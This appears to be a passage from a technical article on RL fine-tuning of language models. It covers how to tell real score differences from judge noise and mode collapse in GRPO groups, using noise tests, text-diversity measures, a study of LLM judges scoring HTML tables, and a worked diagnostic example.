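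He and colleagues conclude that an early reading can identify poor configurations before they waste much compute. That may be true for configurations like theirs, but the correlation does not show that uniform groups caused the low accuracy. All three of the things they varied can affect both quantities:

- A small model fails more problems, which produces all-wrong groups, and it would probably finish with a low accuracy even if every group were mixed.
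- Very hard problems also produce all-wrong groups, and very easy ones produce all-correct groups. Either kind may teach the policy little for other reasons.
- A group of two is uniform at least half the time, whatever the policy's pass rate. Larger groups lower the rate automatically, but they also give the policy more answers to learn from at each step.

A model's accuracy before training may predict its accuracy after GRPO better than the average collapse rate does. In the paper's main results for six models, accuracy on MATH-500 before training has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy after GRPO, compared with −0.81 for the average collapse rate. Six models are too few for precise figures, but these correlations suggest that much of the rate's predictive power comes from how good the model already was. The fitted line also does not hold in other settings. It predicts at most 51.4% accuracy,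 but the 14-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% in the main experiment with an average rate of 0.28.

A separate test varied only the sampling temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the rate fell steadily from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy was highest at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. He and colleagues infer that a low rate is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. The test supports the claim that a low rate is not sufficient better than the claim that it is necessary, since the best runs did not have the lowest rates.

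Removing uniform groups tests causation more directly. In the experiments described earlier, Le and colleagues did this with dynamic sampling, and only one of the two models improved at an equal number of updates. The rate of uniform groups is therefore more reliable as a measure of waste (the share of groups that produced no reward-driven update) than as a predictor of final accuracy.

### When the count is zero but the scores are noise

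A continuous reward model rarely produces exact ties, so the share of uniform groups can stay at zero even when every difference in score is noise. The 8-billion-parameter probe described earlier had an average within-group spread of 0.0005. That is 500 times the threshold for the Advantage Collapse Rate, so a group with this spread would count as healthy.

Rounding can cause the opposite error. Reward models often produce scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values are about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8. Two answers that would score 5.02 and 5.03 at higher precision therefore tie. The developer should raise the precision before concluding that the reward model can't distinguish the answers.

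The right threshold depends on the scorer's noise, which has to be measured, so a larger threshold does not solve the problem by itself.

### A test for noise

For a judge, the test is to score the same completions several times with the same prompt and settings as in training. Let ν² be the variance of the repeated scores for one completion, averaged over the completions. Let s² be the variance of the scores in the group, using one score per completion and dividing by G − 1. Then, if the errors are independent of quality,

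share of the variance that is not noise = 1 − ν²/s²

If s² is 4 and ν² is 1, about three quarters of the variance comes from stable differences between the completions. If s² is no larger than ν², the group is near-uniform.

One group is not enough to judge the scorer. If eight answers are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation ν, the observed spread s will fall between 0.56ν and 1.42ν in 90% of groups. About one group in 20 will exceed the upper limit and seem to contain a real difference when it contains none. Averaging s² and ν² over 50 or more prompts gives a steadier comparison. Scoring eight answers to each of 50 prompts five times takes 2,000 judge calls, which is practical at a few checkpoints but not at every step.

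Kim ran a test of this kind on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which graded HTML versions of table images from 0 to 100 and scored each of 312 outputs three times. All three scores agreed for only 68.6% of the outputs, even though the temperature was set to zero, which is meant to make the model choose the most likely token every time. The gap between an output's highest and lowest score averaged 2.58 points across all outputs and about 8 points among those whose scores differed, with a maximum of 25. A single noise figure would therefore be too high for most outputs and too low for the rest.

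The judge's rankings were also unstable. Each table had eight outputs, and the same output or outputs ranked first in all three rounds for only 41% of tables. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36. Three unrelated rankings would average 0.33, so this is hardly better than chance, although frequent ties make W hard to interpret. Kim's requests went through more than one server system, which may have caused some of the variation. A training run that sends requests to several servers would have the same problem.

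Zhang and colleagues measured repeatability by asking a judge for the same verdict five times and averaging the agreement over all ten pairs. Checking all the rubric's criteria in one call lowered this agreement in seven of eight settings. But agreement alone can be misleading, because a judge that gives every answer full marks agrees with itself perfectly, so the variation between repeats has to be compared with the spread of scores within the group.

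They also added an instruction that made the judge stricter or more permissive about evidence, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same. This reveals borderline verdicts that depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. Repeated calls with one prompt may miss these verdicts.

Rescoring does not work for most learned reward models, since they always give the same text the same score. Their errors depend on the text, so the text has to change. A developer can ask a language model to rewrite each completion several times without changing its content, discard any rewrites that change the meaning, and score the rest. The variance between the scores of one completion's rewrites then replaces ν². Changing one feature at a time, such as turning a paragraph into a bulleted list, also shows which features raise the score.

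Rewriting an answer sometimes makes it clearer, so part of the variation in scores may correctly reflect a change in quality. Hardly any rewrite of a poem leaves its quality unchanged. The estimate is most reliable for factual answers, where people can easily check that two versions contain the same information.

Neither version of the test shows that stable differences are correct. A judge that always scores longer answers higher will give similar scores each time. Only a comparison with human preferences, known answers or another independent measure can reveal that kind of error.

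### Measures of the texts

Measures of how varied texts are range from exact matching to comparisons of meaning, and the same group of answers can look varied by one measure and uniform by another.

The simplest measure of uniform answers is the share of completion pairs that are identical. It takes almost no compute, but it counts two texts as different even if only a comma has changed. Duplicates also provide part of the noise test without extra work, because if a scorer gives identical texts different scores, the difference must be noise.

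N-gram measures compare short sequences of words. One common version is

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences in the group / total number of n-word sequences

For n = 2, eight copies of a poem with 100 word pairs, all different, score 100/800, or 0.125. Eight poems that share no word pairs and repeat none score 1. Longer texts reuse more phrases, so a change in average length can change the score even when the variety of ideas stays the same. The score is also high when a policy tells the same joke in eight different ways.

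An embedding model can detect that repetition. It converts each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The average cosine similarity over all pairs then measures how alike the group is. Answers to one prompt always share a topic, so this average needs a baseline, such as the average for the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Embeddings can also miss small but decisive differences, such as those between two solutions that are identical except for a final answer of 12 or 15.

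The measure closest to mode collapse is the number of different ideas. A language model or a person sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. If q is the share of answers in a cluster, then

effective number of clusters = exp(−Σ q · log q)

The exponential of the entropy of the cluster shares equals the number of clusters when they are all the same size. If five answers share one idea, two share another and one has its own, it is 2.46 instead of 3. The result depends on how finely the sorter divides ideas. Small groups also miss rare ideas, since an idea that appears in 5% of a policy's answers will appear in only 34% of groups of eight. Sampling 50 or 100 answers to a few fixed prompts at each checkpoint is better.

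Token entropy, the policy's uncertainty about the next token, is at each position

−Σ p · log p, summed over the vocabulary

and trainers such as TRL log its average over all positions. It needs no extra sampling, but its connection to ideas is loose. Suppose a policy chooses between two completely different 200-token poems with its first token and then recites the chosen one without any uncertainty. Its average entropy is only 0.0035, although it writes two poems equally often. A policy that writes random digits has an entropy of about 2.3 and has nothing to say.

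von Csefalvay suggests a cheaper signal, the variation in length within a group. The guide's code warns when the standard deviation falls below 10 tokens, and the guide says that such a fall often precedes mode collapse, though it gives no data for this. A prompt that asks for exactly 50 words will set off the warning even if all the answers are different.

### Separating identical answers from a coarse judge

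Combining the two kinds of measure can show why scores tie. Kim's study provides the data for this. A generator turned each table image into HTML, then revised it seven times using the judge's comments. The judge scored all eight versions. A separate metric, TEDS, measured each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. The tables came from FinTabNet, a collection of financial reports, and OmniDocBench, which covers many kinds of document.

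| Pairs of versions of the same table | Tied on FinTabNet | Tied on OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.0% | 68.9% |
| Pairs with different HTML | 49.1% | 37.5% |
| Pairs with different HTML and TEDS more than 0.05 apart | 42.2% | 23.6% |

The datasets are almost the same in the first row but not in the second. Identical HTML accounted for about 78% of the ties on OmniDocBench and about 61% on FinTabNet. A better judge could not have separated those pairs. The ties in the last row need another explanation, since the versions differed in both text and measured accuracy. TEDS rewards particular formatting conventions, so some of these differences may not matter to a reader, but that is unlikely to explain all the ties.

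The counts also imply that the judge gave identical versions the same score only about 84% of the time on FinTabNet and 90% on OmniDocBench, so its scores were noisy as well as too coarse to separate many different versions.

These percentages should not be taken as typical of RLHF. Each version revised the previous one and the generator's temperature was zero, so identical outputs were much more common than they would be among independent samples. The eight versions of a table contained an average of only 3.3 different texts on FinTabNet and 2.7 on OmniDocBench.

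Kim also scored FinTabNet outputs with other judges. The last column gives the rank correlation between a judge's scores and TEDS, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judge | Tables | Distinct scores | Scores of 95 or more | Ties, different HTML | Correlation with TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 476 | 12 | 79.8% | 49.1% | 0.10 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 476 | 20 | 89.2% | 50.4% | 0.12 |
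| Claude 4.6 Opus | 75 | 30 | 48.8% | 32.9% | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 43 | 9.7% | 12.7% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 143 | 47 | 4.6% | 6.4% | −0.06 |

The stricter prompt included a warning that Gemini's earlier scores had clustered too high and an instruction to use the whole scale. The share of scores at 95 or above then rose, so instructing a model to spread its scores does not always work. The two GPT models used many more values and tied far less often, but their scores had no detectable relation to TEDS. Someone who checked only the tie rate would have seen the switch to GPT-5.4 nano as a great improvement.

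### Finding the cause

The table combines the measures and lists the most likely causes, though others are possible. "Below noise" means the spread is no larger than the variation measured in the noise test. Variety is low if the answers express one idea in nearly the same words.

| Score spread | Variety of texts | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Low | Mode collapse, or a prompt with one short answer | Sample the reference model on the same prompt |
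| Zero | High | All answers right or all wrong, a lenient judge, or too few score values | Read the answers, check the stored solution, and compare pairs directly |
| Below noise | Low | A noisy scorer reacting to trivial differences in nearly identical texts | Score exact duplicates, then look for lost variety as in the first row |
| Below noise | High | A saturated scorer, or answers of equal quality | Average repeated scores, then ask people to compare pairs |
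| Above noise | Low | A small but important difference, or a scorer that consistently favours some wording | Find the words that differ and score rewrites |
| Above noise | High | Usable scores, or a consistent bias | Compare the ranking with human preferences and with length |

Suppose a policy writes eight explanations of photosynthesis for a child, and a judge scores them from 0 to 100. The judge then scores each one five more times.

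| Main idea | First score | GRPO advantage | Mean of five new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking with sunlight | 92 | −0.71 | 92.4 |
| Cooking with sunlight | 92 | −0.71 | 92.8 |
| A factory in a leaf | 93 | 0.71 | 92.2 |
| A solar panel | 92 | −0.71 | 93.0 |
| Cooking with sunlight | 94 | 2.12 | 92.6 |
| A factory in a leaf | 92 | −0.71 | 92.0 |
| A solar panel | 93 | 0.71 | 93.2 |
| A fairy tale | 92 | −0.71 | 92.2 |

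The group has three distinct scores, so the Advantage Collapse Rate would not count it, although 11 of its 28 pairs (39%) tie. The variance of the first scores, s², is 0.57. If the five new scores for an answer have an average variance, ν², of 1.0, then the spread in the first scores is smaller than the scoring noise.

The eight answers are varied. No two are identical, and they form clusters of three, two, two and one, which gives an effective number of 3.75 ideas. The group therefore belongs in the fourth row of the diagnostic table, where the next check is to average repeated scores for each answer. Averaging five scores should cut the noise variance from 1.0 to 0.2. The eight means have a variance of 0.18, about what noise alone would produce, so even the averages show no real difference between the answers. The answer that GRPO would have reinforced most strongly, with an advantage of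 2.12, has a mean score of 92.6, which is ordinary for the group.

Human preferences can help show whether the judge is missing differences or the answers are equally good. If several people independently prefer the same answers, the judge is saturated on this prompt and needs a better rubric or direct comparisons. If their preferences are evenly split, the answers are about equally good for this purpose, and the trainer should give the group little or no weight.
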